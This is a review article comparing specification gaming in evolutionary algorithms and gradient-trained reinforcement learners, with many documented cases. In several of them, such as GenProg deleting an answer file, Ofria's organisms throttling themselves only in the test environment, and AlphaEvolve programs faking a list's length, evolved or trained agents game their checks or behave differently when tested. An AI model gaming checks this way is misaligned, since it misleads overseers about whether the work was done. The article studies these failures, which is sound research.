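# Specification gaming by evolved agents and by gradient-trained reinforcement learners

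## What specification gaming is and how the two kinds of training work

A program that learns by trial and error is trained on a score, and it can raise that score without doing the job. In a Lego-stacking task published in 2017, a robot arm had to place a red brick on top of a blue one. The designers rewarded it for the height of the red brick's bottom face when the arm was not touching the brick. The arm learned to turn the red brick upside down, which also raises the bottom face and is much easier than lifting the brick and setting it on the blue one.

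Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues retell this case in *Specification gaming* (2020) and give the behaviour its name. Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the stated objective without achieving what the designer intended. Many authors call it "reward hacking". Researchers have reported it for decades in evolutionary computation, where a program breeds candidate solutions and keeps the better ones, and more recently in reinforcement learning, where training adjusts an agent, usually a neural network, to make rewarded actions more likely. They disagree about whether one kind of training is more prone to it than the other.

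The concept applies to both kinds of training. *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (Lehman, 2019) defines reward hacking in evolution as the search finding an unexpected way to maximise the fitness function, the automatic score on which evolution selects, without achieving the real goal. Lehman's example, taken from the reinforcement learning literature, is a cleaning robot that earns fitness for each mess it cleans and so makes new messes to clean.

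There is also a formal version, from Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Call the rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does a policy, $\pi$. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the total reward a policy can expect under the reward function the designer wrote down, and $J_2(\pi)$ the total under the one the designer really cares about. The two reward functions are hackable if some pair of policies comes out in opposite orders:

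$$J_1(\pi) > J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi') > J_2(\pi).$$

Almost every pair of reward functions is hackable over the set of all policies that may randomise their actions. The exceptions are pairs that rank all policies identically and pairs in which one reward is constant. Over a finite set of policies, there are useful exceptions. Hackability means that a loophole exists. Its definition doesn't involve a training algorithm, so whether evolution or reinforcement learning is likelier to find the loophole is a separate question.

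### Score exploits and simulator exploits

Flipping the brick is a score exploit, because the arm stayed within the rules of its environment and used a flaw in what the designers rewarded. Another example is a boat that circles to collect bonus targets instead of finishing its race. A simulator exploit uses a bug or a missing constraint in the environment itself. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a simulated robot that was meant to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground.

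The two large collections of anecdotes in this field make much the same distinction. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) separates "misspecified fitness functions" from "unintended debugging", in which evolution exposes a software or hardware bug nobody knew about. A sequel, *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), covers machine learning more widely and separates gaming the training signal from breaking the constraints of the environment, though it describes its categories as "somewhat overlapping".

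They overlap. Krakovna and colleagues also count the sliding robot as a misspecified task, because its designer made a wrong assumption about the simulator's physics. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, a theoretical paper from 2026, makes the relation exact by replacing the two reward functions in the formula above with two accounts of how the environment responds to actions, one wrong and one true. If the two accounts rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, an agent can exploit the wrong one. Every such case can be converted into a case of reward hacking by using the difference in how often the two policies take each action in each state as a second reward function. The reverse conversion is not always possible. Suppose one reward function gives points only for pressing the left button and the other only for pressing the right. They conflict directly, but no error about the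 environment's dynamics could produce that conflict, because neither reward depends on the environment's state.

So one can always redescribe a simulator exploit as a flaw in some reward, though it may be a reward no designer would have thought to write. The theorem also applies only if there is a true environment that the simulator can misrepresent. A video game has no such environment behind it, so whether a glitch that yields points is a bug or part of the game depends on what its makers intended.

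A second boundary, between specification gaming and desirable novel solutions, is at least as unclear. AlphaGo's Move 37, which surprised expert Go players and helped it win a game against Lee Sedol, was also an unforeseen way to raise a score. Krakovna and colleagues place it on the same spectrum as the flipped brick and acknowledge that they have no objective way to tell good surprises from bad ones.

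### How evolution produces the next candidate

An evolutionary algorithm needs copying, random variation and selection. When the candidate is a neural network, its weights form one long list of numbers, the parameter vector $\theta$. The algorithm runs the network through a whole episode, such as a complete game, and uses only the total reward from that episode, $F(\theta)$.

The genetic algorithm is the plainest case. Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neuroevolution*, used a deliberately simple one to train networks of over four million parameters to play Atari games, with a population of about a thousand. Each generation goes like this:

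1. Score every network in the population.
2. Keep the top $T$ as parents and discard the rest.
3. Pick a parent at random and add Gaussian noise to all of its weights, $\theta' = \theta + \sigma\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a vector of random numbers and $\sigma$ sets their size. Repeat until the new population is one short of full.
4. Fill the last place with an unaltered copy of the best network, a practice known as elitism.

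A network can score well by luck, so Such and colleagues tested the ten best networks of each generation for thirty more episodes before choosing the elite. Unlike many genetic algorithms, theirs did not combine two parents to produce offspring.

An evolution strategy keeps one central parameter vector instead of separate lineages. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, tested a canonical version from the 1970s. In each iteration, it makes $\lambda$ noisy copies of the centre $\theta_t$, scores them, and keeps the best $\mu$. The new centre is a weighted mean of these copies, with more weight on the higher-ranked ones. In their Atari runs, $\lambda$ was 798 and $\mu$ was 50.

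OpenAI-ES, which Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, introduced, also perturbs a single centre, but it learns from the bad copies as well as the good ones. Its update is

$$\theta_{t+1} - \theta_t = \frac{\alpha}{n}\,\big(Z_1\epsilon_1 + Z_2\epsilon_2 + \dots + Z_n\epsilon_n\big).$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the current parameter vector and $n$ is the number of noisy copies. Copy $i$ has weights $\theta_t + \sigma\epsilon_i$, where $\epsilon_i$ is its noise vector. $Z_i$ is that copy's normalised score, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate, which scales the step. If a copy scored above average, its $Z_i$ is positive and it moves the parameters in the direction of its noise vector, while a below-average copy moves them in the opposite direction. Salimans and colleagues normalised by replacing scores with ranks, so that one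 extremely high score could not dominate the update, and they tried every noise vector together with its negative.

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, apply nearly the same rule to language models with billions of parameters, using only thirty copies per iteration. They subtract the mean from each score and divide by the standard deviation. They also fold the original formula's factor of $1/\sigma$ into $\alpha$, which gives the form above.

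OpenAI-ES doesn't keep any individual network from one update to the next. Each update moves the centre of a cloud of altered copies, aiming to raise the copies' average score, and the algorithm may never have scored the new centre itself. *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (2017) distinguishes this from the textbook method, which makes tiny changes to the parameters to estimate the gradient at one particular setting. A genetic algorithm with elitism can keep a single exceptional network unchanged until another scores higher.

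### How a reinforcement learner uses its reward

Gradient-trained reinforcement learning records which action the network took in each situation during an episode and assigns credit to those actions. It then changes the network's weights using backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing how each weight affects a network's output.

Policy-gradient methods do this directly. The network outputs a probability for each action, the agent draws an action at random from those probabilities, and training raises the probability of draws that turned out well. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, start from the usual estimate of the gradient,

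$$\hat g = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\,\hat A_t\big],$$

an average over time steps $t$. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction in weight space that makes action $a_t$ more likely in situation $s_t$. The advantage $\hat A_t$ is the credit: how much better things went after the action than a second, learned network, the value function, had predicted.

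Proximal policy optimization (PPO) performs several rounds of updates on each batch of experience, which can ruin a policy if the steps get too large. PPO therefore clips the ratio of each action's new probability to its old one in the training objective, removing the incentive to push the ratio beyond a narrow band, typically 0.8 to 1.2. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with that band and −0.39 with no clipping or penalty.

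For a language model, the actions are tokens, the word fragments it writes one after another. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, which drops the value function. The model writes a group of answers to the same question (64 in the DeepSeekMath training run), and a reward model scores each one. The algorithm then subtracts the group's mean from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. In the basic version, every token in an answer receives the result as its advantage. GRPO also penalizes KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the one it started from.

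GRPO normalises rewards with the same arithmetic as Qiu and colleagues' evolution strategy. Both methods score each answer as a whole, relative to other answers. They differ only in the next step, where GRPO multiplies the result by a backpropagated gradient and the evolution strategy multiplies it by a noise vector.

Q-learning takes a less direct route. The network in Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, does not output action probabilities. It predicts, for every available action, the total future reward that will follow, with later rewards counting for less. Their agent, DQN, mostly takes the action with the highest prediction and now and then a random one: always at first, one time in ten after a million frames. It stores each step as a record of situation, action, reward and next situation. Training draws old records at random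 and moves the prediction $Q(s,a)$ towards the target

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'),$$

the reward that actually came plus the network's own best forecast from the next situation $s'$, shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$. The gradient corrects a forecast, and behaviour changes because the agent acts on the forecasts. SAC, which turns up in several later comparisons, combines the two approaches: it learns forecasts from stored experience and trains a separate, randomised policy against them, with a bonus for staying random.

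### Where the families meet

All these methods need some randomness to discover anything. Most reinforcement learning uses action noise, a fresh random draw at each step. Evolution uses parameter noise, which perturbs the weights once and then keeps them fixed for the whole trial. *Parameter Space Noise for Exploration* (2017) explains that an agent returning to the same situation will almost certainly act differently under action noise, but will repeat its earlier action under parameter noise.

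OpenAI-ES and REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, share a derivation but add noise in different places. Both estimate the gradient of an average score over random draws by multiplying each score by the gradient of the log-probability of its draw, then averaging. REINFORCE draws actions, while OpenAI-ES draws parameter vectors from a Gaussian around $\theta_t$. For that Gaussian, the gradient of the log-probability is $\epsilon/\sigma$, which gives the update rule above. Chrabaszcz and colleagues therefore call the OpenAI algorithm "equivalent to a policy gradient algorithm". Salimans and colleagues show that, because OpenAI-ES puts the noise in the parameters, the variance of its gradient estimate does not grow with the length of the episode. The variance of the policy-gradient estimate grows roughly in proportion to that length, because the log-probability of a sequence of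 actions is a sum over every step.

Such and colleagues class Q-learning, policy gradients and OpenAI-ES together as gradient-based and leave the genetic algorithm on its own, because it estimates no gradient. The canonical evolution strategy falls in between. It moves in a promising direction by averaging its best copies, but that step was not derived as a gradient. Zhang, Clune and Stanley (2017), in *On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, measured how closely OpenAI-ES resembles ordinary training by correlating the ES gradient with the backpropagated one on a digit-recognition problem, where they could compute both. Milano and Nolfi (2022), in *Qualitative Differences Between Evolutionary Strategies and Reinforcement Learning Methods*, chose to compare OpenAI-ES and PPO because these are the most similar members of the two families.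 Both learn only from the current policy's behaviour, and both pass a gradient to the Adam optimizer.

The best-matched experiments therefore compare methods that are close together on this spectrum, and a difference between OpenAI-ES and PPO may not hold between a genetic algorithm and PPO.

This report classifies a system as gradient-trained reinforcement learning if training uses the reward to update the weights by backpropagation through a policy or value network. It classifies a system as evolutionary if training varies whole candidates at random, scores each as a whole, and builds the next ones from those scores alone. OpenAI-ES is evolutionary by this rule, but the report lists its results under its own name. A Q-learner that explores with parameter noise still counts as a reinforcement learner, and the report mentions the noise.

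Some systems use both evolution and gradient training on the same agent. *Combining Evolution and Deep Reinforcement Learning for Policy Search* (2022) surveys these systems, including algorithms that evolve policies alongside gradient updates and algorithms that use evolution to pick single actions. This report labels them "hybrid", notes what each part does, and doesn't count them as evidence for either family. It classifies programs that evolve through mutations proposed by a fixed language model as evolutionary, and states the source of the mutations.

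Researchers have given three answers to whether evolution or reinforcement learning games its objective more. The first is that evolution does. Milano and Nolfi supply a possible reason, which is that evolution can settle on simple, exact strategies that PPO cannot reach because its actions are noisy. The second is that reinforcement learning does. Qiu and colleagues report this from language models, and Dharna and colleagues imply it when they call models trained this way "exceptionally prone" to hacking their objectives. The third is that setup and reporting account for the difference. This fits Krakovna and colleagues' conclusion that the fault lies in the task specification, and Mnih and colleagues' remark that evolved Atari players exploited design flaws after training repeatedly on identical, deterministic games.

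## Exploits reported from evolutionary computation

### Simulated creatures

The best-known cases come from Karl Sims, who in 1994 evolved creatures made of jointed blocks, along with the networks that controlled them, in a physics simulation. Each creature in a typical population of 300 had about ten simulated seconds to swim, walk or jump, and then received a single score. The top fifth survived, and their mutated or recombined offspring filled the other places, with higher scorers producing more offspring. Many of the winners move in a lifelike way. *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994) shows these successes and also points to a reel of "bloopers", outtakes in which the creatures cheated in unexpected ways.

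The score for walking was a creature's average speed over the ground. Lehman and colleagues, including Sims, report that creatures evolved tall, rigid bodies and fell over. Some added a somersault, which carried them further. If a uniform tower of height $h$ topples, its centre of mass moves sideways by about $h/2$, so its average speed over a trial of $T$ seconds is about $h/(2T)$. Any mutation that makes the body taller therefore raises the score, and the creature needs no limbs or coordination.

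To stop creatures from scoring by falling over, Sims let them fall before the trial began. He ran the simulation without friction or muscle forces until each creature's centre of mass stopped sinking, then started scoring. In another experiment, pairs of creatures competed for a cube between them, and falling onto it would have been an easy way to win. Sims again settled the bodies first, and also started each creature behind a plane that sloped up and away from the cube, so that taller creatures had to start further back. Some of the evolved competitors still fell forward onto the cube, reaching out as they went. Sims listed this among the methods that worked, although falling had been an exploit in the first experiment.

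Falling is a score exploit, since the physics was right. The swimmers exploited errors in the physics. Sims's first simulator used Euler's method, which moves the simulation forward in steps of length $\Delta t$ and treats speed and acceleration as constant within each step. This adds a little energy whenever something oscillates. For a frictionless spring with angular frequency $\omega$, each step multiplies the energy by

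$$1 + \omega^2 \Delta t^2,$$

so slow movements gain almost nothing and fast ones gain a lot. Creatures evolved that twitched small body parts very quickly, and the surplus energy drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. The system that Sims published uses a more accurate integrator, which estimates its own error and adapts the step size.

Sims's jumping creatures exploited a bug in the collision code. If a creature knocked two of its own corners together in a certain way, the error threw it into the air. After Sims fixed this and other faults, evolution produced movement that obeyed the simulated physics. Sims came to believe that if a simulator leaks energy anywhere, even through rounding errors, evolving creatures will inevitably exploit the leak.

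Jumping also proved hard to score. Peter Krcah, using a different simulator, first scored creatures by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. This usually produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but occasionally it produced a tall, static tower whose centre of gravity was high from the start. Krcah then scored creatures by the greatest height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground. Some of the resulting creatures were extremely tall and scored nearly ten times better.

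Krcah watched the creatures jump and found out how they earned their scores. Each was a long vertical pole with a few large blocks on top. It kicked its foot off the ground and toppled head first, which swung the foot high into the air. The score tracked a part that started at the bottom and ignored where the rest of the body went. Flipping the Lego brick exploited the same flaw. Sims had scored jumping by the height of the creature's lowest part. If that means the lowest part at each moment, a somersault earns little, because the head is then the lowest part.

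*Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers* describes how Taylor and Massey rebuilt Sims's system in 1999 and early 2000 on ordinary PCs, using the commercial physics engine MathEngine. They scored swimmers on how far the centre of mass moved. Many populations filled up with creatures that gave one push at the start and then coasted to a halt. These creatures outscored most of the random ones in the early generations, so selection kept them, and there was often no easy series of mutations from one push to repeated pushes. Sims had dealt with this by giving more weight to speed late in the trial. Taylor and Massey found that such a score helped somewhat, though populations still got stuck fairly often.

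Other creatures started folded up and then unfolded in one direction, which shifts the centre of mass without any swimming. Taylor and Massey tried other measures, such as the distance moved by the body part that moved least. They thought a careful enough score could rule out every unwanted behaviour, but writing one defeated part of their purpose, which was to evolve creatures from a high-level description of the task.

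The commercial engine had faults too. Some creatures moved so violently that numerical errors built up and their body parts flew apart. Taylor and Massey counted the engine's warnings and stopped the trial of any creature that caused too many, or that moved so fast it must already have exploded. They found similar weaknesses in other engines.

Nick Cheney's soft robots could affect the time step of their own simulation. In *Unshackling Evolution* (2013), Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues built robots from small cubes of soft, stiff or pulsating material and scored each robot on how far its centre of mass had moved after ten pulses. Lehman and colleagues report that the simulator in Cheney's work saved computing time with a rule of thumb that treated bodies with more cubes as less stable and simulated them in finer steps. Some robots evolved to have only a few cubes, so they were simulated in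 coarse steps. Within one such step, the lowest cubes could sink into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed them out with a strong corrective force, which made the robot vibrate swiftly across the ground.

The developers raised the minimum body size, increased the damping on contact with the ground, and changed how the time step was calculated. Bouncing alone isn't suspicious, since one of the ordinary gaits that Cheney and colleagues catalogue, the "Jitter", moves by bouncing the back of the body up and down. An observer can recognise the small robots' vibration as an exploit only by seeing that they are sinking into the floor.

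### Controllers, game players and digital organisms

Some exploits arose in experiments where evolution could not change the body. Robert Feldt (1998) evolved programs to brake an aircraft landing on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable, and the program sets the pressure on two drums attached to the cable. Feldt wanted many different versions, on the theory that versions that fail in different cases can compensate for one another's failures, and tested eighty of them on 10,000 cases.

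Feldt had expected the problem to take many generations, but nearly perfect programs appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. This made Feldt suspicious, and after finding no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, he suspected the simulator. The programs were creating forces too large for the computer to store, so the value overflowed and rolled over to zero. The simulator then registered no stress on the aircraft, the cable or the pilot, and gave a perfect score. According to Lehman and colleagues, the episode contributed to later ideas about using evolution to test software. *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases* (Feldt, 1999) proposes evolving programs early in a project to learn which inputs are difficult and what effect each requirement has.

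In 1997, students in Risto Miikkulainen's graduate AI class at the University of Texas at Austin wrote programs to play five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. One entry was an evolved neural network whose output units used an exponential function, so it could output enormous coordinates. It evolved to open with a move extremely far away. The opposing programs enlarged their representation of the board to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed, which the scoring rule counted as a loss. The move was arguably legal on an infinite board, and the flaw lay in the opponents' code and the scoring rule.

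*NERO*, a video game released in 2005, has robots whose controllers evolve while the game runs. Players place walls to train the robots to go round obstacles. During development, the robots repeatedly evolved a wiggle that exploited a little-known bug in the Torque game engine and carried them straight up the walls. After the developers closed the loophole, the robots evolved to walk round the walls.

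Unlike all of these cases, Charles Ofria's had no fitness function. Ofria worked with digital organisms, programs that copy themselves and compete, so those that replicate faster spread. An organism could speed up its replication by performing certain tasks. To study how organisms evolve to withstand harmful mutations, Ofria tried to remove beneficial ones. After each mutation, the system paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent.

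Replication rates stayed level for a while and then began to climb. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs. They passed the test and replicated quickly everywhere else. Ofria then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the normal environment. This helped, but organisms evolved that performed the useful tasks only some of the time. One that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test and could still gain from the task later. Ofria then stopped relying on the separate test, tracked replication rates along each line of descent, and deleted any organism, as it ran, that would have outpaced its ancestors. This worked.

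A constant feature of a test can also reveal the answer. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved networks that were supposed to learn, within their lifetimes, which objects were food and which were poison. The best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensory input. The experiment had always alternated food and poison, so a network could score well by responding as if the next reward would be the opposite of the last. Randomising the order solved the problem.

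### Programs evolved to pass tests

Software repair is the only one of these cases with a count. GenProg evolves patches for faulty C code. Its fitness function is based on the tests that the patched program passes, and its mutations delete, reorder or copy the program's existing code. *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* (Weimer, 2013), a talk by one of GenProg's developers, lists what happened when the tests were weak.

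In an early trial of GenProg on a web server, the bug was a security hole in the function that accepts data from users, and five tests covered ordinary requests such as fetching a page. GenProg removed the function. Adding a sixth test led to a good repair. MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program and tested whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program always return an empty list, which passed because an empty list counts as sorted.

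Some exploits interfered with the scoring mechanism itself. In one case, a set of tests compared a program's output with a file of correct answers. One candidate deleted that file and output nothing, so the comparison passed. With the file gone, every other candidate in the population also received full marks. Lehman and colleagues report that many perfect scorers appeared at once, although inspection showed that their code was still broken.

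In another case, PHP's test program and GenProg's wrapper around it interpreted an error code differently, so when GenProg produced a program that always crashed, the crash registered as a pass. Some candidates slept forever and evaded the limit on processor time, because a sleeping program uses almost none. Weimer advises anyone writing tests for automatic repair to check whether an empty program, an infinite loop or a program that always crashes could pass them.

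Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness of Generate-And-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, measured how much of GenProg's apparent success was of this kind. GenProg's developers had reported fixing 55 of 105 defects. Qi and colleagues called a patch plausible if the program then gave the right output on every existing test, and correct if it removed the defect. For 37 of the 55, no reported patch was even plausible. The evaluation scripts for PHP and another program checked only the exit code, the number a program returns when it stops, and not the output. One accepted patch for PHP made the program exit immediately.

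Qi and colleagues applied the same analysis to two systems that search in other ways. They also built Kali, which can only remove functionality.

| System | Search method | Defects reported fixed | With a plausible patch | With a correct patch | Plausible, but equivalent to removing functionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | genetic programming | 55 of 105 | 18 | 2 | 14 of 18 |
| AE | adaptive search | 54 of 105 | 27 | 3 | 22 of 27 |
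| RSRepair | random search | 24 of 24 | 10 | 2 | 8 of 10 |
| Kali | removal only | – | 27 of 105 | 3 | all |

RSRepair's row is the most relevant to comparing training methods because random search produced much the same mixture of false and real fixes as evolution did, though on a smaller set of defects. In these programs, it was so easy to pass the tests by removing code that the search did not need selection over generations, so the weak tests explain the result better than the evolutionary algorithm does.

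The recount also complicates the claim by Lehman and colleagues that, in all the GenProg cases they describe, better fitness functions or restrictions eventually led to properly repaired programs. Qi and colleagues corrected the evaluation scripts, added tests that exposed the false patches, and reran GenProg on the 103 defects it had not correctly fixed. It produced patches for two, and for none after they added two more tests. The developers' own fixes for these defects lay outside the set of changes GenProg could make, so better tests could not have led it to them.

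GenProg's developers accept part of this criticism. In *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (2025), Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues write that tests are always a partial specification, and that some program can always satisfy the tests without satisfying the full requirement. But they argue that judging a patch by whether it matches the human fix is too strict. One GenProg patch for the directory server OpenLDAP removed a faulty loop and, as a side effect, limited a tag to 127 values. OpenLDAP defines only 30 such tags, so the patched program behaved the same in practice.

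The researchers also defend some repairs that delete functionality. In one trial, a patch closed a security hole in PHP but disabled the replacement of single characters in text. When they replayed 12,000 historical PHP requests, the share whose output changed by even one byte was not statistically different from zero. If the vulnerability is severe and no human is available, such a patch may be what the operator wants, though this would not justify a patch that makes PHP exit as soon as it starts. Whether a deletion counts as specification gaming therefore depends on the purpose of the repair, which the tests don't record.

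### Language models as the source of mutations

GenProg's mutations could only rearrange existing code. In newer systems, a language model writes the mutations. AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, starts from a description of the problem, an initial program in Python and an evaluation function. Language models propose changes to the program, the evaluation function scores each result, and evolutionary selection guides further proposals. A run can last several days and produce tens of thousands of programs.

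Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months, on problems in combinatorics, geometry and probability. They call reward hacking a frequent failure in these experiments. AlphaEvolve cannot alter the evaluation function, but one user reported that it had created a new type of list and changed the meaning of its length. A Python program can define its own kind of list and set what Python's length function returns for it. An unaltered evaluation function that measures such a list therefore receives whatever number the candidate program sets.

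Other candidates got a high score by returning a type of data that the evaluation function was not written to handle. Some runs made a series of tiny improvements that were due to chance. One of the mathematicians said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating." They seldom found such problems by reading code, because the programs often run to more than a thousand lines. Instead, they looked at the shape of the score chart, to see whether the gains were larger than rounding error, and at pictures of the mathematical objects the programs had constructed.

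An inflated score does more harm in an evolutionary search than in a simple list of results, because high scorers become parents. When Taylor and Massey evolved their one-push swimmers, the top fifth of each generation passed unaltered into the next and was also favoured for breeding, so an early trick could take over the population before anything better appeared. AlphaEvolve's interface displays candidates as a family tree, so users can trace a suspicious branch back to its origin and stop the run.

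It is safer to remove such candidates before they reproduce. Sims gave a score of zero to creatures whose parts remained stuck inside one another, Taylor and Massey aborted the trials of exploding bodies, and Ofria deleted organisms that outpaced their ancestors. Bäuerle and colleagues report that before the main run of AlphaEvolve, users run a short local test of the evaluation function, and a second AI system, the critique agent, scans the set-up for known kinds of reward hack. Some users also added secondary measures so they could ask for the best score among solutions with no violations. The critique agent caught common problems early, but new hacks still emerged during the runs. When they did, users typically stopped the run, revised the evaluation function and started again.

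These reports are weaker evidence about evolution than the older ones, because AlphaEvolve's mutations come from a model trained by gradient descent. Bäuerle and colleagues attribute the ingenuity of the hacks to this model. Dharna and colleagues note that developers commonly use reinforcement learning to teach such models mathematics and coding, and argue that large pretrained models can "supercharge" older failures. A language model can write a new list class with a false length in a single step, which a random mutation would be very unlikely to do. The redefined list therefore shows that evolutionary selection retains an exploit once a candidate contains it, but gives little information about how readily random variation would have produced it.

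### Common features of the cases

Many of the experimenters used simulators that they or their research groups had written. Sims wrote the physics for the block creatures, and Cheney's robots ran in a simulator from the same research group. New code has more undiscovered bugs, which probably explains some of the reported exploits. It can't explain all of them, because exploits also occurred in MathEngine, a commercial product, and Torque, an existing game engine.

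Evolution also exploited an energy model that physicists considered well vetted. William Punch worked with the physicists to evolve low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using the model to score them. Evolution placed all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists patched the model, but the next results broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration. The model may have worked well for the arrangements that physicists normally consider, but the search was not restricted to those.

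Many of the experiments also let evolution change more than behaviour. A creature can win by being tall only if the algorithm can change its height, and Cheney's robots could enlarge the time step only because they could shed cubes. GenProg and AlphaEvolve rewrite whole programs, which can then exploit the scoring system's files, error codes and data types. Training only a controller for a fixed body rules out many of these exploits, whichever algorithm is used. Exploits still occurred with Feldt's brake programs, which controlled a fixed mechanism, and with the robots in *NERO*, which could not change their bodies.

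In most of these cases, the score summed up a whole trial in one number. An average speed does not distinguish a fall from a walk, and a win by forfeit counts the same as a win on the board. Evolution therefore favours the walk only if it scores higher. Sims, and also Taylor and Massey, gave extra weight to the end of the trial, which restored some of the timing information lost in the total. If a reinforcement learner's rewards add up to the same total, it gets just as much credit for the fall.

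## Exploits reported from gradient-trained reinforcement learning

### Scores borrowed from games

The best-known case from reinforcement learning is the boat that circles to collect bonus targets in CoastRunners, a racing game that OpenAI included in an internal benchmark for racing agents. Human players see the goal as finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points only for hitting targets along the course. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei explain in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) that the company had assumed a high score would reflect a well-run race.

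The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear after a boat knocks them over. It learned to turn in a large circle, timed to hit each target just as it reappeared. Although the agent kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way, it scored 20% more than human players on average, and more than is possible by completing the course normally.

Krakovna and colleagues describe the targets as a shaping reward, an extra reward for intermediate behaviour that makes a task easier to learn. Here the game's designers had supplied it, not OpenAI. Shaping can change which policy is best unless it is "potential-based". To build a potential-based reward, the designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, such as the distance covered along the track, and pays the agent the change in that number at each step. Ignoring discounting, the payments over an episode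 add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

A boat that keeps circling back to its starting point earns no reward for the movement itself, but it is rewarded again on every lap for hitting a target that reappears.

In the dungeon game NetHack, a player wins by fetching an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and bringing it back to the surface. Agents do this too rarely to learn from it, so researchers usually reward the game score, which rises with monsters killed, gold collected and levels descended. According to Dharna and colleagues, many high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition learned to "camp" on the early levels, killing monsters there and making no progress towards the amulet.

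The organisers' account makes this look much less like learning. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) reports that some agents stayed near the top of the dungeon, but describes the restriction as intentional. Hand-written programs took the first three places. The best entry in the neural category was a hybrid whose trained network took control only when a monster was near. That network could move, strike or shoot in eight directions and do a few other things, such as wait or pray. It could not take the stairs, so the hand-written rules must have kept this agent on the first level. Another neural entry also stayed on the first level and may have learned to do so.

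The competition's ranking system gave people a reason to write such rules. It ranked entries by number of wins and then by median score over thousands of games, and it required every entry to play all the character types, including weak ones. No entry won a game, so the median score determined the ranking. An entry could raise its median by keeping weak characters alive a little longer, but extra points from a strong character did not help once its score was above the median. Some entries therefore saved time by ending games once they reached a certain score. The human teams probably did most of the specification gaming in this competition.

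### Rewards and checks that researchers added

In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a small army has to beat an opposing one, and a separate learner controls each of its units. The designers added a shaping reward for damage to enemy units' hit points or shields. Units of one race, the Protoss, regenerate their shields. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the designers, told Dharna and colleagues that the trained armies passed up chances to kill these units. Instead, they let the shields recover and then shot the shields down again.

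If an enemy has $h$ hit points and $s$ shield points, killing it outright yields $h+s$ points of damage. Each full recovery of its shield makes another $s$ available, but a dead unit yields nothing more. Like the boat's targets, the shields that earned reward could be replenished.

Peter Whidden trained an agent to play *Pokémon Red* and rewarded it for novelty, because the game can require tens of thousands of actions before anything important happens. The program stored shrunken screen images, compared each new screen with its nearest matches, and rewarded the agent when the difference exceeded a threshold. The agent soon left the starting room, but then it stopped in one part of the first town, where animated water, flowers and walking characters kept combining to produce screens that counted as new. Whidden raised the threshold, and the agent went on to explore the rest of the map.

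Sometimes the flaw lies in the code that checks whether the agent has succeeded. In 2024, Klissarov and colleagues trained a NetHack agent with a reward model distilled from a language model's judgements of what looks like progress. They tested it on finding the Oracle, a character who lives between the fourth and ninth levels, but the check only tested whether an Oracle symbol was next to the player. The agent passed 40% of the time, which no earlier method had approached, without leaving the first level. It hunted for a monster called a yellow mold, killed it and ate it, which causes hallucinations. A hallucinating player sees each monster as a different random one at every step, and eventually one of them looked like the Oracle.

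Earlier agents had not found this loophole, and the researchers suspected that their agent found it because it explored better. This fits a warning by Krakovna and colleagues that a very good algorithm may find an intricate exploit that a poorer one would miss.

OpenAI's Minecraft agent exploited rewards that were based on the contents of its inventory. The agent first learned to imitate people in online videos, and reinforcement learning then rewarded it for obtaining particular items. If a player clicks an item in the recipe book and closes the inventory at the right moment, the item appears in the inventory without being crafted. The item is unusable, but the reward function counted it. The agent collected its reward for a crafting table this way, but without a real table it could not make the pickaxe it needed for later rewards.

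A second version of the agent, which had imitated only the first few minutes of human games, did not get stuck on this exploit. Its developers think it already knew how to craft basic items properly. Once an agent can regularly earn the later rewards, using the fake table loses more reward than it gains, so training should discourage it.

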